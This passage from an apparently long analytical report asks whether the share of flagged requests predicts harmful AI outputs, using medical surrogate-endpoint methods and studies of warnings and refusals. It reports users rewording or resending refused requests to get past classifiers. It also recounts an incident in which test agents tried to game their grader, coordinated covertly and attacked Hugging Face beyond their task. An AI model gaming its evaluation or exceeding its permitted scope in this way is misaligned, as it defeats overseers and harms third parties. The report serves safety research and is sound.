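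VanderWeele also asked whether the intervention might change the surrogate in some people when the surrogate affects the outcome only in others. For example, a notice listing forbidden subjects might deter 1,000 novelists from each asking a question about poisons that the classifier would have flagged and the model would have answered harmlessly. The notice might also prompt 100 other people to each send a flagged request, 10 of whom get harmful answers. Flagged requests would then fall by 900 and harmful answers would rise by 10, even though the model is the same and every additional harmful answer follows a flagged request.

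### Conditions that rule it out

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from a 2024 paper by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. For a classifier that either flags a request or doesn't, they amount to this:

1. Flagged requests get harmful answers at least as often as unflagged ones, with and without the intervention.
2. The intervention does not increase the share of requests that the classifier flags.
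3. The intervention does not increase the rate of harmful answers among flagged requests, or among unflagged ones.

A little algebra shows why these are enough. Let q₀ be the share of requests that the classifier flags without the intervention and q₁ the share with it. Let h₀(1) and h₀(0) be the rates of harmful answers to flagged and unflagged requests without the intervention, and h₁(1) and h₁(0) the same rates with it. The change in the overall rate of harmful answers is then

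(q₁ − q₀) · [h₀(1) − h₀(0)] + q₁ · [h₁(1) − h₀(1)] + (1 − q₁) · [h₁(0) − h₀(0)].

The first two conditions make the first term zero or negative, and the third does the same for the other two terms, so harm can't rise if all three hold. If harm rises while the first two hold, the rate of harmful answers must have gone up among flagged requests, unflagged requests or both.

Input risk is only q, so it can show whether the second condition holds, but checking the others requires labelled answers to both flagged and unflagged requests. A company that has collected those labels with and without the intervention has already measured the intervention's effect on harm. The conditions are therefore mainly useful for the next intervention, when the company has to assume that they still hold.

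### A warning that makes people reword their requests

In this invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 prompts a month, and its classifier flags 10% of them. Flagged prompts get harmful answers 2% of the time and unflagged ones 0.1% of the time, for a total of 2,900 harmful answers a month. The company then adds a warning for users who are about to send a risky request, and the number of flagged prompts halves.

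The amount of harm depends on what people send instead of the other 50,000 requests. They might ask about something harmless. Or they might ask for the same thing in milder words that get past the classifier and also work better on the model, producing a harmful answer 6% of the time.

| | Before the warning | After, if people change the subject | After, if people reword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
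| Harmful answers to flagged requests | 2,000 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) | 1,000 (2%) |
| Unflagged requests | 900,000 | 950,000 | 950,000 |
| Harmful answers to unflagged requests | 900 (0.1%) | 950 (0.1%) | 3,900 (0.41%) |
| All harmful answers | 2,900 | 1,950 | 4,900 |

Input risk falls from 10% to 5% in both cases, but the warning cuts harm by a third in one and raises it by 69% in the other. The company couldn't tell the two cases apart by analyzing the scores, however much data it had. Reading the answers to every flagged request wouldn't help either, because the harmful share of those answers is 2% throughout.

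The usual sanity check also misses the problem. If people reword their requests, flagged requests still get harmful answers about five times as often as unflagged ones. The ratio was 20 before, but anyone checking would still conclude that the classifier is a good risk marker. The warning meets the first two conditions and violates the third. In the formula, the fall in flagged requests accounts for 950 fewer harmful answers, and the higher rate among unflagged requests accounts for 2,950 more.

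This result depends on the assumption that reworded requests get harmful answers 6% of the time. If they got them only 2% of the time, as they would have in their original form, the total would stay at 2,900. Harmful outputs rise only if rewording makes a request more likely to get a harmful answer. Karne's results give some reason to expect this, since they imply that harmful requests a safety monitor misses are more likely to get an answer than those it catches.

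The warning's effect also depends on how many people persist. If reworded requests have the same 6% rate, the warning does more harm than good once more than a third of the 50,000 requests return in reworded form.

### What people do after a refusal or a warning

There is little evidence on displacement, and the most useful study concerns refusals rather than warnings. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compares such conversations to show how a refusal affects what the user does next.

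Kireyev applied this to public logs of conversations with 15 models, which had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. There was no clear effect in the other six. So refusals stop some people, at least for the rest of that conversation.

The concern here is users who continue after a refusal. In one set of risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal retried the refused request or escalated it. Jailbreak-style tactics appeared in 17.3% of these messages, compared with 4.6% of messages after the model had complied. Of all the follow-ups, 41% were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and it often produced the content it had just refused.

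This is a very pure form of displacement, because an empty message contains nothing for a classifier to flag. A classifier that scores only the latest message would record a risky request followed by a harmless one, so one that reads the whole conversation would do better.

These users weren't typical, though. Empty messages made up at most 5.5% of follow-ups in every other set, and Kireyev attributes the pattern to persistent users who returned many times. The platforms behind the logs also attract enthusiasts and people testing the models, so the pattern might be less common on an ordinary consumer product.

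One service's logs also can't show which users left for another. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, one participant described switching to Google's Gemini after refusals from ChatGPT. OpenAI's input risk would have fallen slightly, but the person still wanted the same help, and whether the outcome was better or worse depends on how Gemini answered.

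More research exists on warnings in web search. Google Search displays a message above the results when it classifies a query as seeking child sexual abuse material. In February 2025 Google changed the message in eleven regions to emphasize the consequences for the searcher and where to find help, instead of reporting. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared the change in those regions with the trend elsewhere. The new message reduced further queries of this kind in the same session by 3.8 percentage points relative to the old one.

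That is good evidence that wording matters, and some of these people were probably deterred. Umbach and colleagues also review randomised experiments in which warnings turned some men away from decoy websites. But the Google study's outcome is itself a kind of input risk, because it counts queries that a classifier recognises, on one search engine, within one session. Someone who rephrased the query until the classifier missed it, or went to another search engine, would count as deterred.

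A warning can also help people without reducing flagged requests. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) analysed about 20 million searches on a dark-web search engine, of which just over three million triggered a warning. Redesigned warnings led more people to click through to sources of help than a neutral message did, but did not measurably reduce the number of searches that triggered a warning. Input risk would therefore have shown no benefit from the redesign. Similarly, gamma-interferon prevented infections without changing the biomarker.

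The surrogate can also improve while the outcome worsens within one conversation. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), a simulated user talked to a chatbot for many turns. The user's messages generally became safer over the conversation, while the chatbot's answers became less safe. The gap was clearest after 30 to 40 turns. The study didn't test longer conversations as an intervention, but a company could easily cause them by raising a message limit. Its average input risk per message might then fall while its answers became less safe.

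None of these studies follows the same people as they reword a request or change services and then labels the answers they end up with. A study would have to do both to replace the invented 6% with a real number. It is clear that some people persist after a refusal and others give up, but it is unknown which group matters more for harm.

### Defences that lower one risk and raise another

Direct effects are easier to study because researchers can give the same prompts to a model before and after a change. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) did this for defences that alter the model itself. Each defence was meant to reduce one of three risks (harmful content, social bias or leaks of private information), and the team measured its effect on the other two.

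They tested 32 defended models, of which they had trained 18 and other researchers had released 14. Out of 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change in a risk that the defence wasn't meant to affect. The risk went up in 83 of these and down in 45.

One privacy defence made a small Llama model 35% more likely to comply with harmful instructions. Ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems, with a similar amount of training, made the same model about 6% less likely to comply. This suggests that the defence caused the increase, rather than further training alone.

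For the headline figure, the team ran each comparison five times on the same prompts, changing only the random seed. A significant result therefore shows that the change was larger than the randomness in the model's answers, but not that it would appear with other prompts. One of the nine measures was how often the model refuses innocent requests, which is a nuisance but not a harmful output.

Defences against harmful content had the best side effects. In the models that the team trained, they raised another risk in 9 comparisons and lowered another risk in 17. Defences against bias raised other risks more often than they lowered them, with 22 increases and 8 decreases.

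The study also contains a small surrogate failure. The team measured privacy partly by asking models directly for sensitive information and partly by trying to extract real email addresses from their training data. One defence against harmful content made the small Llama model 31% less likely to comply with the direct requests, but the extraction attack recovered 13% more addresses. In a Mistral model with the same type of defence, compliance with direct requests didn't change but extraction rose by 60%, so testing only with direct requests would have missed the increase in both models.

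The prompts stayed the same in these experiments, so input risk couldn't have fallen, and the experiments demonstrate only a direct effect, not the whole paradox. Meng and colleagues also excluded filters outside the model, and their results don't cover warnings. For the paradox to occur, a company would have to combine such a defence with something that lowers input risk, which is quite likely when one release contains many changes.

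Even a small direct effect could cancel the benefit of reducing flagged requests. In the invented example, halving the flagged requests prevents 950 harmful answers if nothing else changes. But if the rate of harmful answers among the 950,000 unflagged requests rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, that would add 950. An increase of one in a thousand is easy to miss in a test of a few hundred prompts.

### Harm that nobody requested

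AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using tools, can cause damage that has very little to do with what anyone asked for. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did and why. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

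OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a practice program and retrieve a piece of data to prove it. It was instructed to use only that weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. They wanted a general method for fooling the program that they believed would check their work. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

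The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. They also thought that, as part of the scoring, a program would read the records of their work for signs of cheating, but OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

The tasks were about hacking, so the requests weren't simply harmless, but no one asked any agent to attack another company. A decent input classifier would surely have flagged the tasks, but it would have done so for all the agents, including the great majority that never touched Hugging Face. OpenAI had approved the tasks, so its staff would have learned nothing new from a flag.

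Much of the difference between the agents that attacked and those that didn't arose after they received their original tasks. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. An agent's chance of doing harm depended heavily on whether it had found the board, which a score computed from the original task can't reflect.

A classifier that read everything the agents took in, including messages from other agents, might have detected the problem. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its classifiers for hacking during the test, and METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. This supports monitoring agents as they work, but it doesn't support using input risk as a surrogate for harmful outputs, because most of the useful information would come from the agents' actions and messages to each other,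 not from the request.

The case is limited as evidence about ordinary products. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. But about 5% of the agents involved ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. METR also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records, and it warns that those agents made mistakes. Ordinary requests can lead to milder misbehaviour, such as a model using a web browser as a calculator and passing the result off as a search.

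Agents also make it easier for input risk to fall while harm rises. If a company's customers move from asking a chatbot questions to giving agents routine office work, the share of risky requests may well drop, but each request sets off hours of activity, with many more chances for something to go wrong.

### Are these routes too rare to matter?

Someone might reply that these cases are unusual. Most people don't disguise their requests, most safety measures don't backfire, and most agents don't attack other companies. Every surrogate fails in some cases, and a measurement that works nearly all the time is still useful.

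The reply is unconvincing because harmful outputs are themselves rare, so a rare kind of request can easily account for most of them. In the invented example, the reworded requests make up 5% of traffic and 61% of the harm. Severity matters too. The attack on Hugging Face was a single episode, but it compromised a real company's systems, and most people would consider it worse than a thousand overly vivid descriptions of a thumbscrew.

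The share of harm that comes through these routes also grows as safeguards improve. Before the warning, unflagged requests accounted for 31% of harmful answers. If the company had blocked every flagged request, harmful answers would have fallen from 2,900 to 900, and all 900 would have come from unflagged requests. A company that gets better at stopping risky requests should therefore expect input risk to become a worse measure of the remaining harm.

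For a particular product the objection may still be right. If nearly all the harm follows flagged requests both before and after a change, the paradox is unlikely. But checking this requires looking at the outputs that followed unflagged requests, which input risk doesn't measure. This need not be very expensive. In the example, if the company labelled about 4,100 answers to unflagged requests from before the warning and the same number from after it, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.41%.

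## Testing the surrogate across many interventions

One experiment can make a poor surrogate look good. In the invented chatbot example, a warning and a retrained model changed the danger of flagged requests in opposite directions, and the two changes cancelled out. Such changes are unlikely to cancel out in ten consecutive releases, so a company that compared input risk with harmful outputs across all ten would have a much better idea of whether to trust the surrogate. Medical statisticians developed this approach in the late 1990s. They estimate each treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the true endpoint across many trials, then measure how well the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the true endpoint, a relationship called the trial-level association.

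### One point per trial

Imagine a chart on which every trial is a single point. Its horizontal position is the treatment's effect on the surrogate S, and its vertical position is the effect on the true endpoint Y. Daniels and Hughes (1997), in *Meta-analysis for the evaluation of potential surrogate markers*, fitted a straight line through such points:

(effect on Y in trial i) = α + β × (effect on S in trial i) + eᵢ,

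where the leftover eᵢ varies between trials with variance τ². If the slope β is zero, the surrogate is useless. If β isn't zero and τ² is, the effect on S predicts the effect on Y exactly. The intercept α should be about zero, because otherwise treatments that leave S alone still change Y on average.

Daniels and Hughes tested a surrogate using 24 treatment comparisons from 15 trials of HIV drugs. The surrogate was the change in CD4 count over six months, and the true endpoint was AIDS or death within two years. Drugs that raised the count more also prevented more AIDS and death, and the evidence for this relationship was very strong. To check it, they left out each comparison in turn and predicted its result from the others. All 24 results fell inside their 95% prediction intervals, although many of the intervals were so wide that this was an easy test.

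Analyses within single trials had been much less encouraging, suggesting that CD4 count explained no more than about 30% of the benefit of zidovudine, the standard drug. Daniels and Hughes point out that both findings can be true. Even if only a minority of each drug's benefit comes through CD4 cells, the effect on the count is still a good guide to the whole effect as long as that share is about the same for every drug. A drug that works differently might not fit this pattern, and all but two of the trials tested drugs from a single class.

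Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, separated the two kinds of association and gave each a number between 0 and 1. Individual-level R² is the squared correlation between S and Y among patients, after adjusting for the treatment and the trial. Trial-level R² is the share of the variation in the effects on Y that the effects on S account for. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the effects on S and Y in trial i, its simplest form is

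R²(trial) = Cov(a, b)² / [Var(a) · Var(b)].

They tried this on two diseases. In advanced ovarian cancer, the surrogate was the time until the cancer progressed and the true endpoint was survival. Trial-level R² was 0.94 and individual-level R² was 0.89, so they accepted the surrogate. It would save little time, though, because most patients died within a year of progression. In macular degeneration, which destroys central vision, they tested eyesight at six months as a surrogate for eyesight at one year. Trial-level R² was 0.69 and individual-level R² was 0.48, which they judged too low.

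The ovarian result is weaker than it looks. There were only four trials, so Buyse and colleagues treated the hospitals within the two larger ones as separate units, which gave them 50 data points. But every hospital compared the same two drug combinations, so the points are little evidence about other treatments. Chance can also make the effects on progression and survival look correlated when the real effects are unrelated, because a small hospital whose treated patients happen to be fitter will see a better effect on both. A model that separates chance from real differences between hospitals gave a similar R² of 0.95, but its standard error was 0.098 instead of 0.017.

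### How strong is strong enough

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which advises on what health insurers should pay for, has published cut-offs for the correlation between effects. According to Weir and Taylor, it treats a surrogate as highly reliable if the lower end of the correlation's 95% confidence interval is at least 0.85 (an R² of 0.72). It considers a correlation of 0.7 or less (an R² of 0.49) too weak.

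*Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls these values arbitrary, and other researchers use different ones. *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials*, a reanalysis of lung cancer trials, calls values above 0.5 good and those above 0.9 excellent. Regulators often don't require such evidence. Weir and Taylor cite a review of 194 US cancer drug authorisations based on surrogates, which found no documented correlation between the surrogate and mortality for 61% of the authorisations and a high correlation for only 5%.

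R² is also hard to interpret, because a value that looks high can leave a lot of uncertainty about the effect on Y. An R² of 0.72 leaves 28% of the variance unexplained, so the spread of possible effects on Y is still 53% as wide (the square root of 0.28) as it would be without the surrogate. A larger trial doesn't narrow this spread if it measures only S. Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, attribute this objection to the statistician Mitchell Gail and colleagues, who noted that a trial of Y itself can in theory make the uncertainty arbitrarily small.

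The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed in 2006, is more practical. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers predict a benefit on the true endpoint with reasonable confidence. Daniels and Hughes had already worked out something very similar for HIV. In a comparison of typical precision, a drug that raised the CD4 count by 20 cells more than its rival was expected to cut the rate of AIDS or death by 16%, but the prediction interval ran from a 36% cut to a 7% increase. At 40 cells, the expected cut was 29%, and the interval excluded harm, running from an 8% cut to a 47% cut. They concluded that a drug needed a lead of about 30 or 40 cells to predict a benefit, but only 8 of their 24 comparisons reached 30.

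For input risk, the equivalent would be a statement such as "a warning that cuts flagged requests by at least 30% almost always reduces harmful answers". A manager could use that to decide what to do, but couldn't decide from an R² of 0.6.

### Trial-level association in AI products

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this approach to AI. Companies usually test a change first on an eval, a fixed set of tasks on which people or other models grade the system's outputs. They may then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns live users to the old or new version. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, asks when a good eval result is enough to skip the A/B test.

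He argues that most checks of evals don't test whether an improvement on the eval predicts an improvement for users. A developer may instead show that an automated grader agrees with human graders, or that a benchmark ranks models in the same order as people do. A similar problem arises if developers of input classifiers report how accurately a classifier recognises harmful requests and leave readers to assume that fewer flags mean less harm.

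Schultzberg also proves that the capture criterion and the trial-level association are independent, with one example for each direction. Let Z be 1 for users who get the new version and 0 for the rest. For intervention i, suppose that

S = δᵢZ + noise and Y = bᵢS + noise.

Suppose each intervention Z affects the outcome Y only through the surrogate S, so S captures the whole effect every time. Intervention i changes S by δᵢ and Y by bᵢδᵢ. If δᵢ is randomly 1 or 2, and bᵢ is set so that bᵢδᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability regardless of δᵢ, then knowing that S rose by 2 does not help predict whether Y rose or fell, because the effect of S on Y changes from one intervention to the next.

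For the other direction, suppose that

S = δᵢZ + noise and Y = δᵢZ + separate noise.

The two effects are now identical in every intervention, so one predicts the other perfectly. But S doesn't capture the effect on the outcome, because users with the same S still have different outcomes depending on which version they got. Suppose several tutoring programmes each raise pupils' maths marks as much as their reading marks, and the two marks are unrelated within a class. A programme's effect on maths then predicts its effect on reading, even though a pupil's maths mark doesn't help predict their reading mark.

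By this test, input risk could still be a useful surrogate for studying warnings even if it fails the capture criterion, provided that warnings that reduce flagged requests also reliably reduce harmful answers. But it doesn't help with changes to the model when the requests are fixed. The seven models that answered the same prompts differ in harmful answers but not in input risk, so they would all fall on one vertical line on the chart, leaving both the slope and R² undefined.

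### Noise, and a rule for skipping the A/B test

Companies can only estimate the true effects, and noise in the estimates makes the association look weaker than it is. Schultzberg shows that the observed R² is roughly the true R² multiplied by the reliability of each measurement. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between interventions.

His running example is an AI agent that answers customer support requests. The eval measures how often its replies resolve the problem correctly, and the outcome is how often customers need no further help within seven days. True effects on the eval have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. True effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09, which gives 0.5. With a true R² of 0.6, the analyst would see only

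0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

Both 0.6 and 0.24 fall short of IQWiG's standard, but 0.24 makes the surrogate look hopeless. Subtracting the known noise variance from the observed variances before calculating R² corrects for this. In simulations with 200 interventions, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, while the corrected one was too high by 0.03. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by 0.17.

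The company uses the corrected numbers to choose among three actions. It ships the change if the eval result implies at most a 10% chance that the true effect on users is zero or negative. It rejects the change if there is at most a 10% chance that the effect is positive. Otherwise, it runs an A/B test. In the support example, each extra point on the eval raises the expected outcome by 0.093 points. At an eval improvement of 2.94 points, the expected outcome is 0.28 points better, with a standard deviation of 0.22, which leaves a 10% chance of no benefit. The company therefore ships changes that score above 2.94 points and rejects those below −3.02.

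The table gives the results for three strengths of association, assuming that the company knows the true relation and that the effects follow a normal distribution.

| True trial-level R² | Threshold for shipping | Shipped without a test | Killed without a test | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

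Even an excellent surrogate settles fewer than half of the decisions about whether to ship a change, because most changes have small effects, and a small effect on the eval leaves it unclear whether the change helps or harms users. A company also has to estimate the relation between effects on the eval and effects on users from past launches. In simulations with 200 past launches and a 5% target for the share of shipped changes that did no good, the actual share averaged 3% but exceeded the target in 13% of the simulations.

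Another problem with using this rule for safety is that it limits how often a company makes things worse, but not how much worse. A 10% risk of slightly annoying customers is tolerable if the other launches help them, but a 10% risk of more answers about biological weapons is not, because one such launch could outweigh many small improvements. A safety team would need to decide how large an increase in harm it could accept, and then set the threshold so that a larger increase is very unlikely.

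### A test on 183 headlines

Schultzberg then tried the method on real experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors. After exclusions, he had 183 independent headline changes. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was the share of visitors who clicked.

Both measurements were fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise can't explain the low corrected R² of 0.023. Under the rule, a headline could ship without an A/B test only if it improved the score by at least 134 points. The scale only goes up to 100, so all 183 changes had to be tested.

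This is good evidence that the rule rejects a useless surrogate. It is much weaker evidence about evals in general, because Schultzberg chose an eval that measured something other than the outcome. For example, a clear headline can satisfy readers' curiosity before they click. He also grouped the changes into ten classes of 9 to 27 changes, too few to show whether the eval worked for any one class.

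His outcomes are all product metrics, such as clicks and resolved support requests, so his results don't measure how well a surrogate predicts harm. His surrogate also has an advantage over input risk because an eval grades the system's outputs, so its score can at least change when the model does.

### The study that input risk would need

Researchers doing a similar study of input risk would first have to decide which interventions to group together. The obvious class is user-side changes, but a narrower one, such as warnings shown to users of one product, would be safer. Weir and Taylor describe a hierarchy of evidence that reserves the top level for randomised trials in the same disease, with the same class of treatment and the same kind of comparison. The researchers should fix the class before they see the results, because mixing unlike interventions can create a spurious association.

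Schultzberg's simple example of this carries over easily. Suppose a company runs promotions, which bring in new users, and also introduces restrictions. On some scale, promotions raise both input risk and harmful outputs by 3 on average, and restrictions lower both by 3. Within each group, the two effects vary independently, each with a variance of 1, so R² is zero and input risk can't be used to tell which promotion or which restriction is more harmful. But if an analyst pools the groups in equal numbers, the covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so R² = 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. In a large enough sample, that would pass IQWiG's threshold, even though it reflects only the difference between promotions and restrictions, which the company already knew about.

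Pooling can also lead to bad decisions when one group has a real association. Schultzberg simulated two classes with R² values of 0.72 and 0.02, which gave 0.27 when pooled. Under a rule based on the pooled data, with a target of 5%, nearly a tenth of the changes in the weaker class shipped, and 10.6% of those did no good. Analysts can check whether the slope is the same in each class they know about. But if a fifth of the interventions follow a different pattern without their knowledge, they may estimate the overall R² correctly and still get a rule that fails badly. In one such simulation, 26% of the shipped changes did no good, when the rule was supposed to limit that share to 10%.

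For each warning, the researchers would randomly assign users to see it or not, then count flagged requests and harmful outputs per assigned user. Counting per request would be misleading, because a warning that drives away harmless users can raise the harmful share of requests without increasing harm. The classifier and the judge should stay the same throughout, and the follow-up should be long enough to include people who reword a request or come back the next day.

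Researchers should estimate the effect on flagged requests and the effect on harmful outputs from different users. If the group without the warning contains more people with bad intentions by chance, it will have more flagged requests and more harmful outputs, and the warning will seem to have reduced both. The small hospitals had the same problem. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors in the two estimates raised the estimated R² from about 0.6 to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 raised it to 0.98. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each group in half and measuring flagged requests in one half and harmful outputs in the other. Daniels and Hughes, who needed every patient for both measurements, estimated the correlation and adjusted for it.

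The study also has to include warnings that failed to reduce input risk. If a company ran full experiments only on warnings that had already reduced input risk in a pilot, its records would be a biased sample. Schultzberg shows that this selection can make the association look stronger after the noise correction, although the similarity of the surviving warnings might be expected to make it look weaker. In one example, a true R² of 0.6 came out as 1.

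The better the surrogate, the fewer warnings are needed to test it. By the standard approximation for a correlation, and ignoring noise, about 15 warnings would be enough to meet IQWiG's threshold if the observed correlation were 0.95, but about 85 would be needed if it were 0.9. Having few warnings can also make the statistical model harder to fit. When Buyse and colleagues simulated trials with similar effects, they could fit their full model in 98% of runs with 50 trials, but in only 44% with 10.

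Each warning also needs many labelled answers. In the invented chatbot example, 0.29% of answers are harmful. Suppose warnings typically change that rate by about a fifth. Measuring each effect with a reliability of 0.5, as in the support example, then takes around 17,000 labelled answers in each group, so 50 warnings need about 1.7 million. If only 7 in 100,000 answers are harmful, the rate Yu and colleagues estimated for hateful or toxic content, the total is about 70 million. Labelling a larger share of the answers to flagged requests would reduce these numbers, but only the largest companies could run such a study, and only with automated judges.

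An easier option is to introduce one warning in 50 countries and treat each country as a trial, as Buyse and colleagues did with hospitals. That would show whether harm falls more in countries where the warning lowers input risk more. It wouldn't show whether a company can use input risk to choose the better of two warnings, which is what the company would want to know.

None of the studies described so far has this design. Umbach and colleagues studied a warning and Kireyev studied refusals, but neither compared effects on input risk with effects on harmful outputs. Their studies therefore provide neither a trial-level R² for input risk nor a threshold effect that a company could apply.

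### Combining several measurements

A single flag is a crude summary of a request, and a company could also use many other measurements. In 2019 Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several short-term measurements into a single prediction of a later outcome, which they called a surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), on how companies judge experiments, notes that people in industry also use the term loosely for almost any short-term effect they interpret as an estimate of a long-term one.

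The method needs two sets of data. In the historical data, the analyst knows the surrogates S, the users' background characteristics X and the outcome Y, and estimates

μ(S, X) = E[Y | S, X],

the expected outcome for a person with those measurements. In the new experiment only S and X are available. The analyst calculates μ for every user, and the difference in its average between the two groups is the estimated effect on Y.

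*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this approach. First, the experiment must assign people fairly, which randomisation ensures. Second, the surrogates together must capture the whole effect on Y, which is Prentice's condition applied to the full set. The third assumption, comparability, is new. It requires people with the same S and X to have the same expected outcome in the historical data as in the experiment.

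The method can work well. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the index with actual revenue over 18 months. After the first month, the index's estimates of an intervention's effect were indistinguishable from those based on the actual revenue. Using early revenue directly to choose whom to target did not detectably improve on existing practice. However, early revenue is part of the 18-month total, so these surrogates were unusually close to the outcome.

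Measuring more surrogates makes it more plausible that together they capture an intervention's whole effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) accepts this argument but warns that hidden common causes of the surrogates and the outcome can still make the surrogate index overstate an intervention's benefit, and that the surrogate paradox is still possible.

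In the earlier example, a rule deterred hateful requests but not sexual ones. An index that included the kind of request would correctly predict the fall from 161 harmful responses to 132.

If the company instead leaves the rule alone and retrains the model to give half as many sexual responses, the true number falls from 161 to about 99, but the index still predicts 161. Comparability fails because the historical rates came from the old model. More measurements of the request can't solve this. The index would need a variable that depends on how the new model behaves, such as its refusal rate or the scores of a classifier applied to its answers, and it would then no longer measure input risk.

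### Why validation expires

Even a well-validated surrogate needs to be compared with the true endpoint again when the model or its users change. In Hu and colleagues' data, input risk predicted harmful responses from GPT-4.1 but not from gpt-oss-120b. A company that validated input risk on one of these models and then switched to the other would have to repeat the validation. New users can also make an earlier validation unreliable. Suppose a classifier recognises most risky requests in English but few in Indonesian. If the company expands in Indonesia, the flagged share of its traffic will fall even if Indonesian users ask for the same things as English speakers.

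Using the surrogate to make decisions can also make it less reliable. If managers reward a team for lowering input risk, the team will look for the easiest ways to lower it. Some of those changes will reduce harm, but others, such as a notice that teaches people which words to avoid, will only reduce flags. This can happen without any cheating, as when a team tries thirty notices and keeps the one with the fewest flagged requests. That process selects for notices that reduce flags, whether or not they reduce harm. The past interventions used to validate the surrogate were not selected this way, so the old association may not hold for the new ones.

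The company may not notice this, because it no longer measures real outcomes for every change. Under Schultzberg's rule, it A/B tests only the changes with middling surrogate scores, not those with the best or worst. He proves that the data from the tested changes are compatible with any failure rate, from 0% to 100%, among the changes shipped without a test. If the surrogate stops working only at high scores, no analysis of the A/B tests can reveal it.

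In one simulation, a company considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period on, improvements of more than two points on the eval are associated with worse outcomes for users. The company continues to ship about 19 changes per period without A/B testing them, and 31% of these do no good, though the guaranteed maximum was 10%. A monitor on the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs, even though those tests include a few of the affected changes.

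His remedy is to audit a random sample of the changes that the company would otherwise ship untested. Most users get the change immediately, and a small group keeps the old version for comparison, so the audit doesn't delay the launch. The sample has to be random because staff choosing which launches to audit may skip the ones they are most confident about. When the simulated company audited 40% of these launches, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three and a half periods after it began. Useless or harmful launches after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run.

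At that audit rate, with 19 launches per period, the company would run about eight extra experiments each period. If it used input risk as the surrogate and needed 34,000 labelled answers per experiment, as in the earlier calculation, it would need more than 250,000 labels every period. A lower audit rate would also reveal a failure eventually, but it would take longer, and more bad launches would reach users in the meantime.

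Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, advise medical researchers who rely on a surrogate to consider also recording the true endpoint as a secondary outcome. Their trial may be too small to settle whether the treatment helps, but it adds a data point for testing the surrogate across trials and may reveal a harm that the surrogate missed.

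## Measuring harmful outputs directly, with input risk as an aid

Recording the true endpoint is an option only if labelling enough answers is affordable. By the earlier calculation, showing that an intervention halves a rate of 7 in 100,000 takes around 670,000 labelled answers in each arm. OpenAI has already labelled answers on that scale. Its automated graders read about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks of a single model's use, and they could count unsafe answers about self-harm even though these made up only about 4 in 100,000. This weakens the usual case for input risk, which is that harmful outputs are too rare and labelling them is too expensive.

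OpenAI did this to check deployment simulation, which estimates before a new model's release how often it will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method and its record. OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews, according to the company's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026).

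### Simulating a deployment

The idea is to take real conversations that people had with the current model and see how the next model would have continued them. It has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
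4. For each kind of misbehaviour, a grader (another model with written instructions) labels the answers. The share it marks as bad is the forecast.
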